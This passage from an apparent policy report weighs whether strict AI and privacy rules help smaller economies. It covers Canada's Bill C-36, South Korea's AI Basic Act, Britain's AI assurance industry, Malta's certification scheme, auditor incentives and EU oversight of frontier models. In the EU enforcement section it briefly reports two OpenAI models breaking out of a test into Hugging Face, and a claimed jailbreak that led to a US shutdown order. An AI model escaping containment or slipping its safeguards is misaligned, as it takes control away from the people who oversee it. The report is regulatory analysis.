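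C-36 could count against Canada by changing who enforces its privacy law. The Privacy Commissioner, whom both houses of Parliament confirm and who reports directly to them, enforces it now. The bill would give the job to a new five-member commission, chosen by the Cabinet, that also polices online harms. Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, calls this a serious loss of independence and asks whether it endangers adequacy, which requires an independent regulator. David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, has called the transfer unnecessarily risky. Solomon answers in IAPP's *Canada's Bill C-36 introduces privacy reforms, enforcement changes* (2026) that the new body is "an independent regulator" with powers the old office lacked. The current commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, welcomed the bill but is still assessing it, according to JURIST's *Canada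 bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026).

Canada probably won't lose its EU adequacy status over the appointment process alone, because the GDPR lets EU governments appoint the members of their own data protection authorities. Secure terms of office and freedom from ministers' instructions matter more. Gowling WLG (2026) points out that the new regulator would have to consider trade obligations, economic growth and innovation. Britain gave its regulator a similar duty in 2025, and the Commission still renewed Britain's adequacy decision that December.

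Security laws may be the bigger threat to Canada's European recognition, as they were to the American arrangements that the EU's Court of Justice struck down. A 2025 article in the *Balsillie Papers* argues that a separate cybersecurity bill, C-8, could lead the Commission to re-examine Canada, with consequences for airlines, banks and cloud companies. Geist also criticises the government for pressing for compulsory retention of metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, on the same day it promised better privacy. A country can therefore pass a strict privacy law for companies and still lose European recognition because of what it allows its own agencies to do.

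Bill C-36 is still far from taking effect. In the summer of 2026 it was at second reading, with no debate yet (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). When MPs returned on 21 September, it still had to pass committee and the Senate and receive royal assent (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026).

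The new regulator doesn't exist yet either, because a companion bill, C-34, has to create it. That bill would also ban social media accounts for children under 16, and a committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on it from mid-November. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), a Conservative MP cites the government's estimate that setting up the regulator and its rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. Geist (2026) expects no substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later.

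The delay limits what Canada can gain from trust in its law. An EU adequacy decision already covers Canadian exporters, and earlier estimates showed no measurable rise in smaller economies' total digital trade from such decisions. C-36 would mostly protect access that Canadian firms have had for 25 years.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, describe the country as combining development policy with a comprehensive AI statute. The Act supports data centres, training data and small AI firms as well as regulating them. Its main duties on companies are these:

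- Companies that offer high-impact or generative AI must tell users in advance that a product uses it. They must also label generated content, with clearer notices on realistic fakes.
- Suppliers of high-impact AI, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, need a risk management plan, human oversight and records. They must also be able to explain results as far as the technology allows.
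- Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, if the models meet further criteria, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. When the law took effect, officials said no existing model qualified.

A company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the Wellington company were in Seoul, its software for ranking applicants would almost certainly count as high-impact.

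The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, about US$20,000. Fines apply to only three failures: not telling users about the AI, not appointing a local agent where the law requires one, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A supplier with no risk management plan would face a fine only if it disobeyed a ministry order to write one.

| | AIDA (Canada, never passed) | Bill C-36 (Canada, before Parliament) | AI Basic Act (South Korea, in force) |
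|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | High-impact AI | Personal data, including automated decisions | High-impact AI, generative AI and the largest models |
| Would hiring software need a plan for the risk of bias? | Yes | No general duty | Yes |
| What would people learn? | A public description of the system | How companies use their data in automated decisions | That the product uses AI |
| Highest fine | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | 30 million won |

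South Korea's law is stricter than Singapore's guidance and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no penalties for private companies, but much milder than the EU's AI Act.

The small fine makes the law a poor signal. In the earlier example, an unsafe supplier gained US$50,000 per contract by cheating on its certificate, so a US$20,000 fine would not deter it even if inspectors caught it every time. An order to withdraw the product might deter it. The government has also suspended fines for at least the first year to give companies time to prepare.

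### Foreign providers

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the market or users in South Korea. A foreign company without an address in the country must appoint a local agent if it meets any of three tests: worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$700 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about US$7 million), or an average of a million daily users in the country. The agent answers to the ministry on the company's behalf.

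South Korea's thresholds spare small foreign firms the cost of appointing a local representative, which the EU requires of foreign high-risk suppliers of any size. This makes the firms more likely to keep selling in South Korea, but it puts local start-ups at a disadvantage. The start-ups complain that they have to follow the whole law while a foreign rival of the same size has nobody in Seoul for the ministry to question. The rival has the same duties on paper, but the ministry will find them hard to enforce.

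The Act also does little for overseas customers. Its rules on conduct abroad protect the South Korean market and its users, and no rule clearly lets a hospital in Peru complain to the South Korean government about an AI scan reader it bought from a South Korean supplier.

### The first year

In December 2025 the Startup Alliance, a South Korean organisation that supports new companies, surveyed 101 AI start-ups about the coming law. Only 2% had a compliance plan. This figure measures preparation, not cost, though it is often cited as evidence of a heavy burden. The government finalised the detailed rules only in January 2026, so it was sensible for start-ups to wait for them. The survey came before the law applied, so it could not show whether any start-up had delayed a product or moved abroad because of it.

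Between the law's passage and its start date, OpenAI opened an office in Seoul and Amazon Web Services promised about US$5 billion of further investment. These decisions are evidence against the claim that a binding AI law frightens investors away, but they don't show that the law attracted anyone. South Korea has one of the largest groups of paying ChatGPT users and two of the world's main makers of memory chips, which could explain the companies' interest.

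Chips also make it hard to judge the AI Basic Act's effect from export figures. South Korea's exports passed US$700 billion for the first time in 2025, about a quarter of them semiconductors, which the Act doesn't regulate. If worldwide demand for AI servers raises exports again in 2026, that increase will have nothing to do with trust in South Korean AI, and it could easily hide a fall in the much smaller sales of AI software.

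### Pressure from Washington

A smaller economy that writes strict digital rules also has to consider how the United States will react. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory.

Canada had already faced this kind of pressure. Its digital services tax took 3% of what large technology companies earned from Canadian users, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The talks resumed, but Trump ended them again about four months later, in October, over a television advertisement from the province of Ontario.

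In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection. Argentina made a similar pledge in its February 2026 trade agreement, but its pledge is riskier because the EU also recognises Argentina's data protection as adequate. European data might now pass through Argentina to American companies that never joined the EU-US framework. The European Commission considers such onward transfers when it reviews a country, so the pledge may make Argentina's EU recognition harder to defend.

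In a November 2025 joint trade statement with the United States, South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in its digital rules, including those on network fees and online platforms. Under the same deal, the United States lowered its tariff on South Korean cars from 25% to 15%. The statement didn't name the AI Basic Act, but a government that had just protected its car industry this way would hesitate to fine an American AI company.

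Retaliation can fall on industries unrelated to AI, a loss the earlier break-even example left out. In that example, recognition raised sales in one market by US$240 million. Suppose the country also sells US$50 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a new tariff cut those sales by 0.5%, the country would lose US$250 million, more than the whole gain, even if the strict law cost its AI firms nothing.

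AIDA died two weeks before Trump returned to office, so American pressure doesn't explain its failure, though it may help to explain why nobody revived it. C-36 could still cause friction with the United States, which accounts for most of Canada's trade, because it would make companies assess the risks of sending data abroad.

### South Korea against Japan

Canada is a poor control for South Korea. The two countries differ in industry, language and distance from the American market, and Canada faced the possibility of a strict law for more than two years. Japan would be a better control because it is a neighbour with a large technology sector and passed an AI law at about the same time, without penalties for companies. Economists could compare how sales of AI software and services changed in South Korea and Japan after January 2026, if those sales had been growing at similar rates before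 then.

The results for 2026 will probably make strict rules look better than they should. As with the GDPR, investors may not react until enforcement begins, and South Korea has yet to fine anyone under its law, so steady investment in the first year would be weak evidence that the law does no harm. The Act also brought subsidies along with its duties, and the government would be tempted to credit the rules with gains that came from the subsidies.

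The best time to look for a benefit is after December 2027, when the EU's duties for hiring software and similar systems begin. South Korean and Japanese companies will then face the same European requirements, but the South Korean companies will have kept risk plans and records under their own law for almost two years. If that experience helps abroad, they should enter the EU market faster or more cheaply than their Japanese rivals.

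## AI assurance as an export industry

A country that sells little AI of its own could still earn money by checking other countries' AI. Strict rules at home might then increase exports by its auditors rather than its software developers. Britain has published the most detailed figures on this business. Malta's state certification scheme for AI, launched in 2019, has one of the longest records.

### What assurance firms sell

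Assurance firms in Britain mainly sell advice and training on managing AI risks, and software that tests AI systems, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Large firms tend to audit a system throughout its life and recommend changes, while small ones more often review a company's AI policies from a distance.

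The hospital that was choosing an AI scan reader might come across four kinds of check, and each would tell it something different.

| Check | What the checker does | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the scan reader on a set of past scans | How often it was right on those scans |
| Audit | Compares the product, or the supplier's records and procedures, with set criteria | Where the supplier fell short, if it shares the report |
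| Certification | Formally states that a product, process, company or person meets a standard | That the supplier passed, but rarely by how much |
| Accreditation | Confirms that a tester or certifier is competent | Nothing about the scan reader itself |

A good test result may not apply to a particular hospital. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a buyer also needs to know the conditions of the test, how uncertain the results are and whether they hold in its own setting. An AI scan reader that did well on images from new scanners might do badly on those from old ones.

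In November 2024, Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. The industry that DSIT measured therefore sold mostly advice and testing.

### The British figures

DSIT counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of value added (roughly, sales minus purchases from other firms). The estimate comes from a consultancy the government hired. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects that value added could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers remain.

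DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published in September 2025, gives a larger value of "over £18.8 billion" by 2035 if the barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. A ministerial statement on the same day, UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), gives "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum.

The growth rates behind the two projections are easy to work out, because 2035 is 11 years after 2024:

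(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) ≈ 1.18

(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) ≈ 1.30

The lower projection needs growth of about 18% a year for 11 years, and the higher one about 30%. The starting year is doubtful. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists what appears to be the contract for the study, worth £159,725 and ending in March 2024, which is too early for the study to have measured the whole of 2024. If the £1.01 billion is for 2023, the growth rates fall to about 17% and 28%.

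### What the figures count

The definition of the industry is a bigger problem than the starting year. Of the 524 firms, only 84 specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the value added. Another 182 sell assurance alongside other services. The remaining 258, nearly half, are AI developers (225) and companies that use AI and do assurance in-house (33).

Developers need to test their products, and some sell testing tools to others. But a government that hopes to export independent checks should not count developers' work on their own models, and a total that includes so many developers could easily contain a lot of it. The roadmap also counts 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining how that number relates to the 524. If the smaller count leaves out British offices of foreign companies, the difference matters a great deal for who would profit from exports.

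DSIT treats the rise in specialist firms, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84 in a later one, as a sign of a booming market. Some of that growth is probably real, but the two studies may have searched in different ways, and a company that sold "risk management" in 2022 could have started calling the same work "AI assurance" in 2024.

The past growth rate also deserves little weight. Industries that start from almost nothing can grow very fast for five years, but few keep it up for another 11. At today's value added of about £80,000 per worker, reaching the lower projection would take around 81,000 people and the higher one around 234,000. Assurance firms already tell DSIT that they struggle to hire.

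DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the value added of Britain's entire AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024, well below the £18.8 billion that the government hopes assurance alone will contribute. The higher figure is still possible, because the AI sector's value added doubled in 2024 and more AI means more to check. But it is mostly a forecast about AI adoption, and it would be wrong if adoption fell short of expectations, however good British auditors were.

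The UK government's favourite comparison for AI assurance is cyber security. An earlier government report put the contribution of Britain's whole cyber security industry at nearly £4 billion in 2019. The foreword to the 2024 report also gives nearly £4 billion, but for the "assurance ecosystem for cyber security", which sounds like a part of that industry. If the foreword reused the 2019 figure, cyber security is a weaker precedent for a large assurance business than ministers think.

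### The missing export figure

None of these figures measures how much British firms sell abroad. DSIT's report discusses global trade in AI assurance but doesn't put a value on Britain's share, and nobody else seems to have published one. The nearest official categories, software licensing and computer services, are much wider and include everything from payroll software to cloud hosting. Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence* reports that exports in these categories grew by 33% between 2022 and 2023, compared with 13% for other services.

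Britain's claim to lead is based on relative size. DSIT found that Britain's assurance market was larger in proportion to its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. That could mean British firms export a lot, or that British companies buy a lot of assurance at home. The American economy is also about eight times as large as Britain's, so if assurance made up half as large a share of it, the American industry would still be four times the size of Britain's.

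A cheap survey of the 84 specialists could settle this by asking what share of their sales goes to customers abroad. Until someone runs one, the case for assurance as an export industry relies on a guess about that share.

### Who buys assurance, and why

Britain has no general AI law, and its AI assurance market reached its first billion pounds without one. In 2024 the government said it intended to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the market already existed by then. This weakens the claim that strict AI rules create an assurance industry.

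Advocates of strict rules can reasonably reply that strict law in general may well have led companies to buy assurance, even if no AI statute did. Specialist assurance firms find their main customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where demanding regulators have required checks for decades.

Foreign law probably matters too. The DRCF, a group of British regulators, noticed that more customers were looking to the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits when buying assurance. The New York law creates business for auditors directly, since employers there need an independent audit before they use automated hiring tools. The EU's Act creates less than one might expect, because makers of hiring software assess themselves and British firms can't issue EU certificates without an agreement between Britain and the EU, though they can still help customers prepare.

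The industry emphasizes private demand. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes investors who want evidence of assurance before investing, insurers who consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing departments that write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade body whose members sell assurance, and it gives no figures for any of the three. An insurer that charged less for tested systems would be good evidence that the tests identify lower-risk systems, because it would lose money if they didn't.

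Concern for reputation is the best-supported explanation of why customers buy AI assurance. Frontier Economics' analysis, as DSIT summarises it, found that most customers buy it for this reason. These customers may care more about a famous name on the report than about how rigorous the tests were. If so, a well-known accountancy firm has an advantage over a better but unknown laboratory.

The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems makes it possible to test whether European law drives demand for assurance. If it does, orders from companies that sell hiring or credit software in Europe should have weakened in the second half of 2026, while orders from companies that sell only in Britain should not have. Assurance firms have the data to check this, though they may not want to publish it.

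A smaller economy's own AI law would clearly affect domestic demand for AI assurance. Requiring outside audits could make the country a lead market for auditing, as Denmark was for wind power, though local developers would pay for the audits.

### Why Britain started with people

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT compared three ways to show customers that an assurance firm does good work. The government could support professional certification, which vouches for individual auditors. It could support certification of processes, such as a firm's method for measuring bias. Or it could have UKAS, the national accreditation service, accredit whole firms.

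DSIT thought the market was too young for certifying assurance methods or accrediting assurance firms. Technical standards for AI are few and still changing, so a certificate for a particular bias test might give the false impression that experts agree on it. Certified firms would also find it harder to update their methods. Certification can be slow too. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms gave up because of the cost. Accreditation would be difficult because assurance firms do such different work that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

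While methods are still changing, people are easier to certify, because an auditor who understands statistics, law and machine learning can learn a new test. DSIT suggested beginning with auditing, a relatively mature part of the industry. But DSIT thought it too early to regulate the profession, and decided to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurance work requires.

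Choosing professional certification makes sense for quality but less for exports. DSIT lists access to foreign markets as a benefit of process certification and accreditation, because both rest on global technical standards, but not as a benefit of professional certification.

Progress has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the consortium that is meant to build the profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it. In late September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still described the code of ethics and the skills framework as work in progress. An £11 million innovation fund, due to take applications in the spring, was only then opening. The National Physical Laboratory had set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which was still asking for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first.

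That month, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still calling on the industry to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Singapore accredited its first five AI testing firms three weeks later.

### Malta went first

Malta is an example of a small country gaining from being early. In October 2019 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority announced what it called the world's first national AI certification programme in its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines*. At the launch, the responsible minister, Silvio Schembri, talked of AI springing from Malta to the rest of the world, according to MaltaToday's *Artificial Intelligence will be key driver for growth across Maltese islands*. Malta was already promoting itself as "the blockchain island".

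The scheme was voluntary. A developer hired an auditor from the authority's approved list, the auditor examined the system, and the authority decided whether to certify it. The same auditors served cryptocurrency companies, which needed an audit to get a licence. Those compulsory audits may have brought the auditors more business than the AI scheme did.

Uptake among AI developers was most likely very low. The authority doesn't appear to have published a count of the AI systems it certified. Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026) lists more than 1,500 "policy interventions" and about 1,000 public engagements among its achievements, but no certified systems, which it would probably have included if there had been many. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists the programme as inactive and complete (*AI Certification Programme*, 2025).

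A newer scheme with several levels of assessment has replaced it. Under this scheme, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026) is a level 1 recognition for an AI pilot project in smart utilities. The applicant was Malta's environment and energy ministry, so one part of the Maltese government was vouching for another, which may be useful to Maltese citizens but isn't an export.

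The failure has several possible explanations. Few companies anywhere were buying AI assurance in 2019, so Malta may have been too early. Foreign customers had little reason to know the authority's name, and no foreign government accepted the certificate in place of its own checks. EU law then overtook the scheme. The authority's annual report for 2025 calls Malta the first member state to publish legislation that fully implements the AI Act. The authority grew to 44 staff that year, but its role is now to enforce the Act in Malta, as every other member state will do within its own borders.

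Malta's certification was voluntary, so its experience provides little evidence about the effects of strict rules. It is fairly good evidence against the idea that a smaller economy wins a market by being the first to offer a certificate.

### When the client pays the certifier

Exported AI assurance is worth buying only if the assessor is willing to fail its client. But the client usually chooses and pays the assessor, and can switch to another the following year.

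Suppose a certifier makes a profit of £20,000 a year from a supplier of scan readers and expects to keep the supplier's business for ten years. Failing the product would cost the certifier £200,000. If passing a bad product carries a 1% chance of a scandal that costs the certifier £5 million, the expected loss is only £50,000. A certifier that cared only about money would therefore pass the bad product unless the scandal would cost it more than £20 million.

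The best-known warning comes from medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone, and about 300,000 women worldwide received its products. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, had approved the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never tested the implants or examined the business records that might have exposed the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in 2010.

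PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, so the case doesn't prove that fees made TÜV lenient, but it shows how little a paid check may cover. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. The parallel with AI is close because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers how a company is managed, and a certified company can still sell a dangerous product.

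DSIT reports that AI assurance firms often struggle to get training data, models or even documents from the companies they assess. Clients worry about trade secrets, and some don't know what an auditor needs.

Several remedies exist, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

- Surprise inspections make it harder to hide evidence. After PIP, the EU required its medical device certifiers to make one at least every five years.
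- Accreditation puts someone above the certifier who can withdraw its status. Accredited certifiers of management systems also may not act as consultants to the companies they certify.
- A code of ethics or a professional register gives individual auditors something to lose. The British code will be voluntary, so an auditor who breaks it can carry on working.
- Agreed rules on access would stop clients from choosing what to show. DSIT also points to secure computing environments, which let an auditor test a model without taking a copy, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic.
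- Liability to the people harmed raises the cost of passing a bad product.

None of these changes who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested such a change in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

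A government could assign auditors for the AI audits that its own law requires. This would be harder for exports, because a foreign developer that disliked its assigned auditor could hire one in another country. Exporting assurance also weakens the usual political pressure for good supervision, since the people harmed by a bad certificate live and vote elsewhere. Many of the women with PIP breast implants, which were made in France and certified by a German company, lived outside both countries.

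A smaller economy could still regulate its AI auditors strictly. It could make them liable to foreign customers for false certificates, ban them from advising the firms they audit, and publish the names of those it suspends. These rules would cost local AI developers very little unless they bought an audit. Of the strict rules a country might adopt to earn foreign customers' trust, rules for auditors look the most promising, though no country seems to have tried them for AI on a large enough scale to test whether they work.

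### Can a smaller economy keep the business?

Premise 6 is that larger rivals won't erase a smaller economy's lead by copying it. In assurance, they may not need to copy it, because they can open an office there.

Global firms were among the first to win approval in both Malta and Singapore. In 2019, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) approved the local subsidiary of BDO, a global accountancy network, as one of the country's first systems auditors (The Malta Independent, *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA*, 2019). Two years later, BDO Malta described itself as the only company from that first group whose approval the authority had renewed. The authority eventually approved at least five auditors. In Singapore, PwC was among the first five accredited testers.

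Customers who buy assurance to protect their reputation will tend to prefer well-known firms. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups similarly judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. An unknown British laboratory has to persuade a bank in Frankfurt that its tests are good, while one of the big accountancy firms may already be the bank's auditor.

American firms have a different advantage, which is easier access to models. Independent testers need this access, and most of the leading developers are in the United States. DSIT thinks access helps explain why developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain. The same reasoning favours American assurance firms that work near American developers and know their staff. No public figures show American firms' share of the British market, so it is unclear whether they have begun to take it over.

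A country can still benefit from exporting AI assurance when foreign companies own the auditing firms. If the London office of an American company audits a German bank's lending model, Britain records an export and British staff earn wages, though some of the profit goes abroad. Britain would lose more if the company trained its staff in London and then moved the work to a cheaper city. That seems a real risk, because auditing documents is easy to do from almost anywhere.

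Professional certification could give Britain an export that is harder to move abroad. British accountancy bodies already sell examinations around the world, and London-based ACCA has students in most countries. If employers abroad wanted a British qualification in AI auditing, examination fees would be an export even when the auditors worked for foreign firms. But the consortium's first year runs until mid-2027 and covers only the groundwork for such a qualification, which gives American and other professional bodies time to offer one first. One of them, IAPP, already sells a certificate in AI governance.

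## What this means for oversight of frontier AI

Premise 7 is that the rules customers reward also reduce dangers that come mostly from frontier AI, such as a model helping strangers break into a hospital's network. If this is false, a country could sell many AI audits abroad and still do nothing about those dangers.

### What a bank would pay for

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI models that are equally accurate and keep its data equally safe. Developer A charges $1 million a year. Developer B charges $1.2 million because it also tests whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, monitors all its users' accounts for such attempts, and guards the model against theft.

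Suppose B's precautions cut the yearly chance that its model causes a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precautions are worth $50 million a year to the world. If the bank would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage, they are worth $5,000 a year to the bank, but B wants $200,000 for them. Even $5,000 overstates what the bank gains by signing up, because B will probably take the same precautions either way.

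The bank might prefer A, because safeguards that block attackers also block some legitimate requests from the bank's own security staff, who look for the same flaws. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with relaxed safeguards and gave it only to approved partners, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The weaker safeguards were presumably part of the appeal for those partners.

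Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety. If customers paid enough for caution, companies could compete on it and would have less need to coordinate.

The gap narrows when a government can order a model offline. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and a more heavily guarded model, Fable 5, offline worldwide. The order came three days after Fable 5's public release, and the government cited a claimed jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards (CEPS, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, 2026). A bank that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access because of what other people might do with the model. If the bank puts the chance of such an order at 5% a year and the cost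 at $1 million, precautions that prevented it would be worth $50,000. That is ten times the earlier figure but only a quarter of B's extra charge. This value also depends on a government powerful enough to shut the model down, which a smaller economy's government usually isn't.

### Which duties trade would reward

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, American state and foreign laws on frontier AI share four core duties. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all the laws also require developers to secure a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and most protect whistleblowers. The table adds some duties that matter more to ordinary customers.

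| Duty on the developer | Would a customer pay for it? |
|---|---|
| Protect customers' data | Yes, because a leak hurts the customer |
| Explain what the model can and can't do | Yes, because it saves the customer some testing |
| Protect the weights from theft | Partly, because the same security may protect customers' data |
| Publish a safety framework | A little, as a sign of good management |
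| Test for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because most of the danger is to other people |
| Block misuse by other users | Hardly, and less if the safeguards block honest work |
| Protect whistleblowers | No |
| Control models that only the developer uses | No, because they have no customers |

The last row covers models that a company may use for months before it sells anything similar. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that such models may still fall under the EU's AI Act, but concern for its reputation among buyers would not make a developer careful with them.

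Singapore's testing scheme fits the pattern. The four risks in its Starter Kit mainly threaten the company that uses the application or the people it serves, and the sandbox leaves out general-purpose models, which have most of the dangerous capabilities. By the test in premise 7, the duties that help exporters overlap only a little with those that deal with catastrophe.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

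The EU already imposes duties that customers wouldn't pay for. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built them, disclose the copyrighted material they used and inform businesses that build on them. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and reduce risks to society at large. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in South Korea's law. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

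The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, order precautions, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls technical talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when talks aren't enough.

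The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped write the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

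So far the EU has mostly asked questions. An open letter that Uuk describes urges EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. Its signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

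Those staff also have to choose which kinds of harm to focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should also look at threats to fundamental rights, rather than spend all its enforcement effort on hacking and loss of control. A smaller economy with a handful of inspectors would face the same choice, with more at stake commercially. If it wanted its inspectors to help exports, it would probably send them to check hiring tools.

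The American order of June 2026 took effect far faster than anything the EU has tried. Techzine's *The EU AI Act gets serious on August 2* describes the export ban as temporary and the American process as ad hoc, without clear rules. The EU can remove a model only from its own market, while a developer's home government can stop it everywhere. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so smaller economies don't have that power over them.

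### Models withheld from Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, has the best data on what companies do when they dislike a market's rules. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

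| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. They attribute nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power. The reasons come from public sources, so they partly reflect what companies chose to say. Meta, for example, blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" when it kept a Llama model that handles images and sound out of the EU, as SpaceWar reported. OpenAI's video tool Sora was still unavailable in both the EU and Britain in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

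Companies still withhold features. In June 2026 Apple announced that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software, and gave no later date. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals (Stan 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple has an interest in making the law look bad, and the law does not address AI safety.

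News coverage of the GovAI study makes the problem look more current than it is. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, leads with the 11% figure, but the study also found that delays had become rarer and that no company delayed or withheld a public release in either market in the first five months of 2026. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but this isn't reassuring yet because the data end before the Commission could enforce the rules on models. Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models might now reach Europe a few weeks late.

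Britain's results are mildly encouraging for smaller economies. Its data protection law is much the same as the EU's, but it has fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. However, Britain also benefits from having rules similar to the EU's, because a company that has adapted a model to the GDPR can sell it in Britain at little extra cost. A country with entirely different rules would not have that advantage.

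Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year worldwide, 15% of it in the EU. A 71-day delay there costs it about $580 million in sales. In a country that accounts for 0.25% of its sales, the same delay costs about $10 million. If that country required a special test costing $15 million, the developer would lose less by launching there 71 days late than by taking the test, and it might not launch there at all.

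Large fines don't solve this. For the same developer, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is $600 million, or 12 years of sales in the small country. If the developer expected a 10% chance of being fined each year, its expected annual loss would be $60 million, more than its $50 million in sales there, and it would leave. A smaller economy can probably ask developers for a local contact, prompt notice of incidents and copies of documents they already prepare for Brussels, but it can't expect them to change how they train a model.

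### Testing without a law

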